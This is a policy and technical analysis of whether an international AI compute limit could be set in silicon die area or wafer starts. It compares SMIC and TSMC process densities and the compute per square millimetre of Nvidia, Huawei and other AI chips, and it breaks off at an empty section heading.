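# Die area and wafer starts as limits on AI compute across different process nodes

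## What a limit on silicon would count

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) on large numbers of specialised chips. Most proposals for an international limit on AI development target compute, the calculating capacity of those chips, because chips are easier to find and count than data or ideas. These proposals usually count calculations, either the number a chip can do in a second or the number a developer uses to train one AI model. A limit could instead count silicon, the material the chips are made of. An agreement could cap the total area of AI chip silicon, in square millimetres, that a party may make or hold, or the number of silicon discs that its factories put into production each year.

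Factories use different manufacturing processes, and newer ones fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into each square millimetre. Two parties with equal areas of silicon may therefore hold very unequal compute. The effect of a limit also depends on what an inspector counts, and there are several options along the production line.

### From blank wafer to installed accelerator

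An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. Specialist suppliers make the blank discs; PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, lists Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic. They sell to customers including foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs in factories called fabs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, owns no fab and buys from TSMC. Each blank disc that enters production counts as one wafer start, however many working chips it yields.

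Inside the fab, lithography machines project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or lay down new material. Repeating this cycle for every layer takes weeks or months. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Newer ones, made only by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints finer features. Chinese foundries have had only DUV machines for volume production. Some wafers break or fail a check during the process, so slightly fewer wafers are finished than started.

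A finished wafer carries a grid of rectangular dies, each a piece of silicon with one circuit. Testers probe every die to see whether it works, and a saw then cuts the wafer apart. A die that passes counts as good, even if it has a few faulty parts that the maker switches off before selling it. An inspector could then add up the area of all the dies or of only the good ones.

A bare die can't be used until it is connected to power and memory. To make an AI chip, a packaging plant wires one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. A server maker mounts the package on a board, and a data centre installs it as an accelerator. HBM is also silicon, but it comes from other production lines and usually from other companies, so a treaty would have to specify whether its area counts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic,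 Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the finished product as the result of capacity reservations across several companies and jurisdictions, so inspectors may have to count packages in one country and wafers in another.

The size of a chip supply depends heavily on whether wafers, dies or packages are counted. For example, a hypothetical foundry starts 1,000 wafers, each with room for 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, or 60,000 dies in total. If it loses 5% of the wafers and 60% of the remaining dies work, it has 34,200 working dies. If each package holds two logic dies and 95% of the packages work, those dies yield 16,245 working packages.

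| Stage | What an inspector could count | Number | Logic silicon, million mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers enter the fab | Wafer starts | 1,000 | 70.7 |
| Processing ends | Finished wafers | 950 | 67.2 |
| Testing | All dies | 57,000 | 45.6 |
| Testing | Good dies | 34,200 | 27.4 |
| Packaging | Working packages | 16,245 | 26.0 |

This production would exceed a cap of 50 million square millimetres if the cap applied to wafer area, but not if it applied to die area. Counting early in production includes the rim of the wafer, the gaps between dies and the dies that fail, none of which ever compute anything. Counting later gives a closer measure of usable compute, but it can miss a die bank, which is a stock of finished dies that the owner has not yet packaged.

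### Why a treaty drafter would look at silicon

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why hardware suits regulation: large installations are hard to hide, an owner can keep others from using a chip, the quantity of hardware is measurable, and few companies supply it. The small number of suppliers is the strongest argument for counting at the factory. TSMC has roughly 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips are made with versions of its 5nm process, which perhaps two or three plants run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of enforcement measures for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that nobody can currently build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex.

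Chips are much harder to track once they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million include some in China and some with smaller or unknown owners. Satellite images can reveal a data centre with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips by its cooling plant, but a data centre with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also finds that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers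 are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

This advantage depends on the industry staying concentrated. *The Closing Window* raises the possibility that AI chips could be made without today's enormous fabs, but describes this as unlikely in the near term. Huawei is already building its own fabs in China, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Silicon area also has an advantage over other hardware measures because it does not depend on what the maker says about performance. US export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as twice the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The peak figure usually comes from the manufacturer, which has a motive to understate it when a chip is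 close to a legal limit. Checking that figure requires understanding the design or running the chip, whereas measuring a die requires only a sample and a ruler, or at most a microscope.

Arms control offers some support for limits set in physical units. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, the weight of water that a hull pushes aside, and the calibre of their guns. Nuclear safeguards count material by weight and adjust for its grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of enough material for one weapon, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. For silicon, the closest equivalent to grade is the process used to make it.

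### Process nodes, and two parties to compare

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N5, also called its 5nm process. The number once referred to the size of the smallest feature on the chip in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but it no longer matches any actual feature size, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes. A smaller number still means a more advanced process, at least within one company's range.

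Process names can mislead badly when comparing companies, so a treaty that sorted chips by the number in the name would be sorting them partly by marketing. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that the finest wires in N+3, a process from China's leading foundry, SMIC, are spaced more tightly than those in Intel's 18A, whose name suggests 1.8 nanometres. Yet 18A packs in far more transistors per square millimetre. Observers also disagree on what number to give N+3. Shilov treats it as a third-generation 7nm process, while SemiAnalysis has put it at about 6nm.

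Two imaginary parties illustrate the comparison. One gets its chips from TSMC's 5nm and 3nm process families, which produced most of the accelerators now in the world's data centres. Processes at 7nm and below brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reports that AI companies are already shifting to 3nm and 2nm.

The other party relies on SMIC's N+2 and N+3. N+2 is SMIC's name for its 7nm process. SMIC used it to make the processor for the smartphone with which Huawei returned to advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei has since run tens of thousands of wafers of its Ascend AI chips on N+2 and N+3. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC is China's only 7nm-class foundry and ran at 93.7% utilisation in the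 second quarter of 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 AI chip designers competing for that capacity.

The industry already states capacity in wafers per month, so a limit on wafer starts would at least use a familiar unit. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's lines at 7nm and below could handle 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026 would then be three-fifths of what TSMC is preparing at 2nm alone. The ratio would be different if measured in compute, because a wafer of chips made on SMIC's N+2 process provides a very different amount of compute from a wafer of 2nm chips.

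More silicon can partly make up for an older process. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a scenario in which SMIC doubles its wafer output and Huawei uses advanced packaging to offset the weaker node. An area cap would directly limit that strategy but not compute gains from moving to a denser process, so the party supplied by SMIC would have reason to object to an equal cap.

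### How far existing proposals go

The draft agreement that covers chip factories most fully is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor the production of AI chips, including HBM as well as logic dies, from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 allows the coalition's governing council to limit total annual output so that no party could build up enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead. The limit would still allow for the replacement of ageing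 chips and some modest growth.

Paragraph 7 gives no unit for that limit, and neither does the definition of an AI chip. Article II describes AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computations, and leaves anything more precise to a future annex. Scher and colleagues defend this approach by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. Inspection routines can reasonably be settled later, but leaving out the unit of a production limit is a larger omission because the unit determines how much each side may build.

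The draft has two measures that might seem to fill the gap. It defines "advanced computer chips" as those made at the 28nm node or a more advanced one, which includes both SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N3. It also measures data centres in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing rate of one Nvidia H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they use the capacity of the whole cluster to decide what needs monitoring.

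This works in a data centre but is little help in a fab, because a die on a wafer is not yet part of any cluster. The die also lacks the large HBM capacity that their notes list as a way to recognise an AI chip, since the memory is added only at packaging. The notes also mention specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the core operation of AI. These are already on the wafer, but an inspector would need access to the design, or a microscope, to find them.

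Other proposals for production limits mostly count chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests fab inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips. It also sketches a complete moratorium, which would need a definition of what to ban but no unit for the quantity produced. Under the plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), countries or blocs would allocate quotas of high-performance chips to their own manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual production quotas for controlled substances. Chipmakers would also log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger used to check declarations, but the quota itself is a number of chips. A count of chips treats a package with one small die and a package with two very large ones as equal,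 so a maker could respond by putting more silicon into each package.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found production caps in only two, the draft by Scher and colleagues and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Four of the eight state numerical thresholds, all expressed as amounts of computation, computing rates or H100-equivalents. National policy also favours measures of computing. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed limiting China's aggregate computing power. US export rules use die area only as the divisor in a measure of performance per square millimetre.

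No published proposal appears to set its limit in die area or wafer starts. Whether either could work depends on whether equal areas of silicon give two parties equal compute, or can be made comparable by correcting for the process node. It also depends on whether an inspector can tell which process and foundry made a given area of silicon, and whether outsiders can observe how much silicon a factory produces even if its owner objects.

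## How a process node sets the number of transistors per square millimetre

Chip designers work from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, and software arranges millions of these cells in rows. All the cells in a row have the same height, so they fit together. The number of transistors per square millimetre depends mostly on how small the process can make these cells.

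A cell's area depends on its gate pitch and its height. Each transistor has a gate, a strip of material that switches the current on and off, and gates cross the row of cells at regular intervals. The distance from one gate to the next is called the contacted gate pitch because it leaves room for an electrical contact between the gates. The cell height is the height of the row. A cell is a whole number of gate pitches wide, so its area is that number × gate pitch × cell height. Transistor density therefore varies roughly as 1 / (gate pitch × cell height). If a foundry shrinks both dimensions by 10%, density rises by about 23%.

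### The Bohr formula

Comparing two processes also requires a fixed choice of cells, since some cells hold more transistors for their width than others. Mark Bohr of Intel proposed the usual choice in 2017. As WikiChip's *MTr/mm²* explains, Bohr's formula uses two cells that almost every library contains. One is the NAND2 gate, a very small logic circuit with four transistors. The other is the scan flip-flop, a large cell that stores one bit. The first counts for 60% of the result and the second for 40%:

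density = 0.6 × (NAND2 transistors / NAND2 area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

Angstronomics, a publication that analyses chip processes, supplies the cell widths. On most recent processes the four transistors of the NAND2 gate take up three gate pitches, and the 32 transistors of the flip-flop take up 19. The second width comes from an Intel presentation and may differ somewhat at other foundries. With these values the formula becomes:

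density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height)

If both dimensions are in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the result is in millions of transistors per square millimetre, or MTr/mm².

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) provide the best public measurements of SMIC's N+3 in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a SemiAnalysis study of a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, under electron microscopes. They found a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres. The product is 0.0130 square micrometres, and dividing 1.474 by that area gives 113.4 MTr/mm². They also measured a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7nm process. N6 has the same gate pitch but a cell height of 240 nanometres, which gives 107.7 MTr/mm², so SMIC's process is about 5% denser.

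Ahmad and Wagner give the cell height of SMIC's older N+2 process as 252 nanometres. They report that N+3's gate pitch is 9.5% smaller than N+2's, so N+2's must be about 63 nanometres. The formula then gives an estimate of roughly 93 MTr/mm², assuming that N+2, like N+3, leaves a gap of one gate pitch between neighbouring cells (a single diffusion break). Older processes leave a gap of two, which makes the NAND2 gate four pitches wide and the flip-flop 20. If N+2 does the same, its density is only about 78 MTr/mm².

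The higher figure, 93 MTr/mm², fits better with how much Huawei's circuits shrank between the two processes. Moving a circuit to 113.4 MTr/mm² should reduce its area by 18% if the starting density was 93, or by 31% if it was 78. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Huawei's processor cores, almost unchanged in design, shrank by about 22%, and they attribute part of that to better layout.

### SMIC and TSMC compared

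For TSMC's N5, Angstronomics measured a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a cell height of 210 nanometres from microscope images of an Apple phone processor. The evidence for newer processes is weaker. In *IEDM 2025*, Jones (2025) reviews the conference paper in which TSMC presented N2 and complains that the paper contains no pitches. In an industry forum thread started by Nenni, *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, a participant listed dimensions for N3 and N2 drawn from public sources. The N2 dimensions give 236.2 MTr/mm², which matches the leaked figure of 236.17 in TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025). The two figures may agree only because they come from the same leak.

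| Process | Gate pitch × cell height, nm | Density, MTr/mm² | Relative to N+3 | Source of the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 63 × 252 | about 93 | 0.82 | Estimate from Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 | 113.4 | 1.00 | Measured by Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N7 | 57 × 240 | 90.6 | 0.80 | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 | 107.7 | 0.95 | Measured by Ahmad and Wagner |
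| TSMC N5 | 51 × 210 | 137.6 | 1.21 | Measured by Angstronomics |
| TSMC N4 | not given | 143 | 1.26 | Density only, from Nenni's thread |
| TSMC N3, standard two-fin cells | 48 × 169 | 181.7 | 1.60 | Nenni's thread |
| TSMC N3E, densest cells | 48 × 143 | 214.7 | 1.89 | Nenni's thread |
| TSMC N2 | 48 × 130 | 236.2 | 2.08 | Nenni's thread |

N7 and N6 have the same dimensions in the table but differ in density by 19%, because N7 leaves two gate pitches between cells and N6 leaves one. An inspector who measured only the gate pitch and cell height would miss the difference in density.

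By this formula, a square millimetre of N5 holds 21% more transistors than one of N+3 and 48% more than one of N+2. TSMC's densest 3nm cells hold about 1.9 times as many as N+3 and 2.3 times as many as N+2. These ratios are a first approximation of how the two parties would differ under an equal area cap.

Density comparisons hold only if both densities come from the same formula, and published densities often do not. Tingbo He, the head of Huawei's chip business, gives 155 MTr/mm² for the company's phone processors before it began stacking logic dies. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) uses the formula 2 / (gate pitch × cell height), which counts one pair of transistors for every gate pitch and ignores the gaps between cells. N+3's dimensions give 154 by that formula, so Huawei's 155 and the 113.4 figure for N+3 describe the same process. Comparing Huawei's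 155 with the 137.6 for N5 would wrongly suggest that SMIC had overtaken TSMC's 5nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a separate teardown of the Kirin 9030, found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Huawei's newer figure of 238 MTr/mm² adds up the transistors in two stacked dies and divides by the area of one, so it is not directly comparable to N2's 236. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites a TechInsights estimate of 313 for N2, a third above the Bohr figure, and warns that the density figure depends heavily on the assumed mix of cells.

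Makers' claims about density gains between generations have caused similar confusion. TSMC said that N5 was about 1.8 times as dense as N7, and analysts multiplied their N7 density by that factor to get about 171 MTr/mm². Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, averaged 134 MTr/mm², which SemiAnalysis calculated was only 78% of the theoretical density in *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*. Angstronomics later showed that the theoretical density was wrong. TSMC had based its claim on the area of a complete processor core, which designers can shrink by accepting a lower speed, and the measured cells were only 1.52 times as dense as N7's. A treaty that took N5's density from TSMC's claim would have overstated it by almost a quarter.

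### How SMIC gained density without EUV

SMIC's N+3 process matches the density of N6, which uses some EUV, with DUV machines alone. A DUV machine can print lines as close as roughly 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The wires in N+3's lowest wiring layer are 32.5 nanometres apart, so SMIC has to turn each printed line into four.

Multi-patterning lets a fab make lines that are closer together than the ones it prints. The fab prints a set of ridges, coats them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' side walls. It then removes the ridges, leaving two narrow walls in place of each one, at half the original spacing. This is double patterning. Repeating the process with those walls as the ridges halves the spacing again and is called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner infer from the shapes of the wires that SMIC used quadruple patterning for the lowest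 wire layer and double patterning for the next two, which have spacings of 38 and 40 nanometres. On N6, double patterning was enough for the lowest wires.

Tight wiring lets SMIC connect cells that it has made smaller by other means. It doesn't make a process dense by itself, and wire spacing does not appear in the Bohr formula. SMIC's N+3 has tighter wiring than Intel's 18A but 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than 18A's densest cells. Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signal wires and allows smaller cells with looser wiring.

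A process can fit more transistors into each square millimetre by using fewer fins per transistor. Fins are thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in all the SMIC processes discussed here. A transistor with more fins carries more current but needs a taller cell. The first fin-based processes had three or four fins per transistor, whereas N+3 has two. TSMC's N6 offers both two-fin cells and larger three-fin cells for the parts of a chip that have to run fast. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in Huawei's chip. SMIC makes its fins taller and narrower than TSMC's, which recovers some of the current but makes them harder to manufacture.

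SMIC also places each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas on N6 the contact sits off to one side and adds to the cell height. N+3 has the single diffusion break too, which saves one gate pitch per cell but makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on its neighbours. SMIC therefore has to control the process tightly, and designers need software that models the effect accurately.

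This approach raises costs and reduces performance. Quadruple patterning needs more masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and each additional step has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 is slightly denser than N6 but less mature and more expensive. The Huawei chip is far less efficient than current rivals. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while a low-power Apple core draws 1 watt and performs 20% better on integer arithmetic. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, and part from Apple's use of newer TSMC processes, which let chips run faster at a given voltage.

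Ahmad and Wagner also project the density of two theoretical SMIC nodes. N+4, with a gate pitch of 54 nanometres and a cell height of 198 nanometres, would reach 137.8 MTr/mm², about the same as TSMC's N5. SMIC would have to run one fewer wire through each cell and use quadruple patterning on at least one more layer, which they expect to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would move power delivery to the back of the wafer and reach 163.6 MTr/mm², still below the density of the ordinary two-fin cells in TSMC's N3.

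Neither process had appeared in Huawei's flagship phones by October 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) that an outside analyst who studied photographs of the new Kirin 9050 Pro identified its logic die as N+3 and its memory die as N+2. If that is right, Huawei's latest gain in density came from stacking rather than a new process.

### Why a whole chip falls short of the formula

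The Bohr formula describes silicon filled entirely with two kinds of logic cell. A real chip also needs memory, input/output circuits, and room for wiring.

Most of the memory on a logic die is static random-access memory (SRAM), which usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. SRAM packs transistors more tightly than logic does, but it has shrunk much less from one process to the next. Jones gives the area of TSMC's SRAM cell at 7nm as 0.027 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* puts it at 0.021 for both N5 and N3, and about 0.0175 for N2. Logic became up to 56% denser between N5 and N3, while the SRAM cell stayed the same size.

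Fukuzaki's TechInsights analysis, *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, attributes the difference between logic and SRAM scaling to the number of fins. Foundries have kept shrinking logic cells by removing fins, but they cannot do this with SRAM because the transistors in the densest SRAM cells already have only one fin each.

SMIC trails TSMC by less in SRAM density than in logic density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate N+3's densest SRAM cell at 0.026 square micrometres. On that estimate, a TSMC N3 die can hold about 24% more SRAM cells per square millimetre than an N+3 die, compared with up to 89% more logic. SMIC's SRAM cells shrank by about 19% between N+2 and N+3, but the N+2 cells were unusually large, so some of that reduction was catching up.

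A block of SRAM also needs circuits to select, read and write its cells. The cache that serves the whole Kirin 9030 stores 25.5 mebibits (about a million bits each) per square millimetre, or 66% of the 38.5 that the cell size alone would allow. Jones's figures for TSMC's 7nm memory give about 67%, so this is not a particular weakness of SMIC's.

Input/output circuits are mostly analog (they handle continuously varying voltages) and benefit even less from a new process. TSMC allows for this when it advertises the density of a whole chip by assuming a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, as Tom's Hardware notes in its coverage of N2. Suppose that a chip with this mix moves from N+3 to TSMC's densest 3nm cells and that the analog part does not shrink at all. The logic then needs 53% of its former area and the SRAM 81%, so the whole chip needs 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.2, or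 71% of its former area. This makes the whole chip 1.4 times as dense as before, while the logic alone becomes 1.9 times as dense.

Cells can sit only as close together as the wires between them allow, and WikiChip notes that designers also have to space out the hottest and fastest parts of a chip. It gives the area utilisation of Huawei's phone processors as 68%, which presumably means that about a third of the area set aside for cells is empty.

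A finished chip's average density, its transistor count divided by its area, reflects all these effects. Apple's A14 has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, or 134 MTr/mm², which is 97% of the formula density for N5. Phone processors tend to come this close, perhaps because dense SRAM makes up for the gaps elsewhere. AI chips can fall much further short. Angstronomics puts Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes on a version of its 5nm process, at around 92 MTr/mm², or two-thirds of the formula density. Alibaba's Yitian 710, a server processor, has a similar average.

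An average of 92 matches the formula density of N5's larger three-fin cells, which designers use where speed matters more than area. These cells have a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 280 nanometres. Angstronomics calls the match a coincidence. The A14 has about 46% more transistors per square millimetre than the H100, although both use the same family of processes. The difference that the formula gives between TSMC's N5 and SMIC's N+2 is only slightly larger, at 48%.

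## Compute per square millimetre, and who gains from an equal area cap

Transistors matter to an agreement on AI only because of the arithmetic they do, which compute density measures directly. Compute density is a chip's peak rate of dense 16-bit operations divided by the area of its logic dies, in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) per square millimetre. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Makers often advertise a higher rate for data in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Sixteen bits is the narrowest floating-point format that all the chips compared here support. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point format.

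### Rates and areas for ten chips

Most of the computing rates are easy to find. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of matrix multiplication on Huawei's chips, gives 989 TFLOPS for Nvidia's H100, 312 for the older A100 and 256 for the first Ascend 910. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 2,307 TFLOPS for Ironwood. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives 4,000 TFLOPS for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation.

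Estimates of the Huawei 910C's compute rate differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts it at 780 TFLOPS, compared with 2,250 to 2,500 for Nvidia's B200, while TrendForce cites 800 for the 910C. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Huawei engineers Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that each chip read 6,688 tokens (fragments of text) a second, or 4.45 for every TFLOPS of capacity, which implies a capacity of about 1,500 TFLOPS. They ran the model in 8-bit integers, which the chip handles at twice its 16-bit speed, so the 16-bit rate is about 750 TFLOPS.

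The newer Ascend 950 comes in several grades that share one die design. Glenn K. Lockwood, whose notes on the Ascend series draw on Huawei's white paper, lists 547 TFLOPS with 36 cores switched on, 486 with 32 and 425 with 28. Huawei's server with eight 950DT chips is rated at 3,400 TFLOPS, or 425 per chip, so it contains the slowest grade. These ratings include the vector units, which handle everything except matrix multiplication. Nvidia leaves vector units out of its figures. The matrix units run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If the vector units do not, the matrix units' own 16-bit rate is the top grade's 8-bit rating (1,034) minus its 16-bit rating (547), or 487 TFLOPS. The same reasoning predicts the chip's 4-bit rating to within 1 TFLOPS.

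Areas are less certain. Nvidia publishes them for the A100 and H100, but says only that Rubin's two dies are as large as the reticle limit allows. That limit, about 26 by 33 millimetres or 858 square millimetres, is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Huawei's areas come from an enthusiast's die photographs, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The only estimate for Ironwood comes from a photograph in which its two compute dies together look slightly larger than the reticle limit, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. Biren, a chip designer in Shanghai, announced both compute and area figures for its BR100 in 2022.

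| Chip | Logic process | Logic area, mm² | Dense 16-bit TFLOPS | TFLOPS per mm² | Source and certainty of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC 7nm | 826 | 312 | 0.38 | Nvidia's own figure |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 5nm family | 814 | 989 | 1.21 | Nvidia's own figure |
| Nvidia B200 | TSMC 5nm family | about 1,600 | 2,250–2,500 | 1.4–1.6 | Two reticle-sized dies, Epoch AI; at most 7% larger |
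| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3P | about 1,600 | 4,000 | 2.5 | HWCooling; at most 7% larger |
| Google Ironwood | not disclosed | about 900 | 2,307 | about 2.6 | Photograph only, judged by eye; 10% error or more |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | TSMC N7+ | 456 | 256 | 0.56 | Die photograph |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | SMIC 7nm-class | 666 | 375–400 | 0.56–0.60 | Die photograph only |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7nm | 1,331 | 750–800 | 0.56–0.60 | Twice the 910B die, so photograph only |
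| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | about 800 | 425–547 | 0.53–0.68 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Biren BR100 | TSMC 7nm | 1,074 | 1,024 | 0.95 | Biren's own figure |

The table's area estimate for Rubin, two dies of around 800 square millimetres, comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. The 910B's rate is half the 910C's because the 910C is two 910B dies in one package.

Rubin does about 3.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre as the best grade of the Ascend 950. Plausible errors in the areas would change that ratio by about 10%, too little to affect the overall comparison. The treatment of input/output circuits matters about as much. Rubin, the Ascend 950 and the first Ascend 910 have some or all of these circuits on separate dies, which the table leaves out. Including the 910's input/output die, about 168 square millimetres, would cut that chip's compute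 density from 0.56 to 0.41.

### How much the node explains

A chip multiplies matrices with a large number of small identical circuits, each of which does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Compute density therefore breaks down into three factors:

compute density = 2 × (transistors per mm²) × (multiply-add units per transistor) × (clock speed)

The process node determines how many transistors can fit on the die. The designer decides how much of the die to use for arithmetic and how much for memory, wiring and control. Clock speed depends on the node, the design, and how much power the package can supply and how much heat it can remove.

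The H100 and one die of the Ascend 910C make a good comparison because their counts of multiply-add units are known or easy to infer. The H100 has 270,336 active units running at up to 1.83 gigahertz (GHz). Each 910C die has 24 active matrix cores. TechInsights gives 4,096 units per core for the first Ascend 910. If Huawei kept that number, each 910C die has 98,304 units and must run at about 1.91 GHz to reach its rated throughput.

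| Factor | H100 | One 910C die | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula density of the node, MTr/mm² | 137.6 | about 93 | 1.48 |
| Multiply-add units per million transistors | 2.41 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| Clock, GHz | 1.83 | 1.91 | 0.96 |
| Compute density, TFLOPS/mm² | 1.21 | 0.56 | 2.16 |

The node and the design contribute almost equally to the gap in compute density between Huawei's chip and the H100, and Huawei's slightly higher clock speed narrows it a little. If SMIC could make the same design at N5's density and the same clock speed, the chip's compute density would rise to 0.83, still a third below the H100's.

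The split between node and design depends on the estimate of N+2's density. If the true density is 78 MTr/mm², the low end of the range that SMIC's cell dimensions allow, the node accounts for a factor of 1.76 and design for only 1.27. TSMC made some of the 910C's dies, but this changes the split little because the formula density of its N7 process is nearly the same as the main estimate for N+2.

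Some of what the table attributes to design may come from manufacturing problems. The first Ascend 910 had 32 cores on 456 square millimetres of TSMC silicon, or 14 square millimetres of die per core. The 910B has 25 cores on 666 square millimetres, or 27 per core. Tom's Hardware suspected that SMIC's process was much less dense than TSMC's and doubted that Huawei had enlarged the cores so much on purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei reduced the number of active cores between the two generations, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

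Power limits clock speed. A higher clock usually needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the clock and with the square of the voltage. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, or 0.86 watts per square millimetre of logic. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which carries the slowest grade of the Ascend 950, stays under 600 watts, or at most 0.75 per square millimetre. The two produce similar heat for their area, but the H100 uses about 0.7 watts per TFLOPS and the Huawei card may use up to 1.4. Huawei could not simply double its clock to catch up, because the chip would produce well over twice the heat.

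The step from N+2 to N+3 shows how a lower clock speed can cancel much of a gain in density. Counting only its matrix units, the top grade of the Ascend 950 has about 184 multiply-add units per square millimetre, 25% more than the 910C, on a node that is about 22% denser. But 487 TFLOPS from 36 cores implies a clock of only 1.65 GHz, down from 1.91 GHz, so compute per square millimetre rose by about 8%. The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on Epoch AI's estimate of the die area and assumes an unchanged core, but 22% more transistors may not yield 22% more compute.

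### Same node, different compute density

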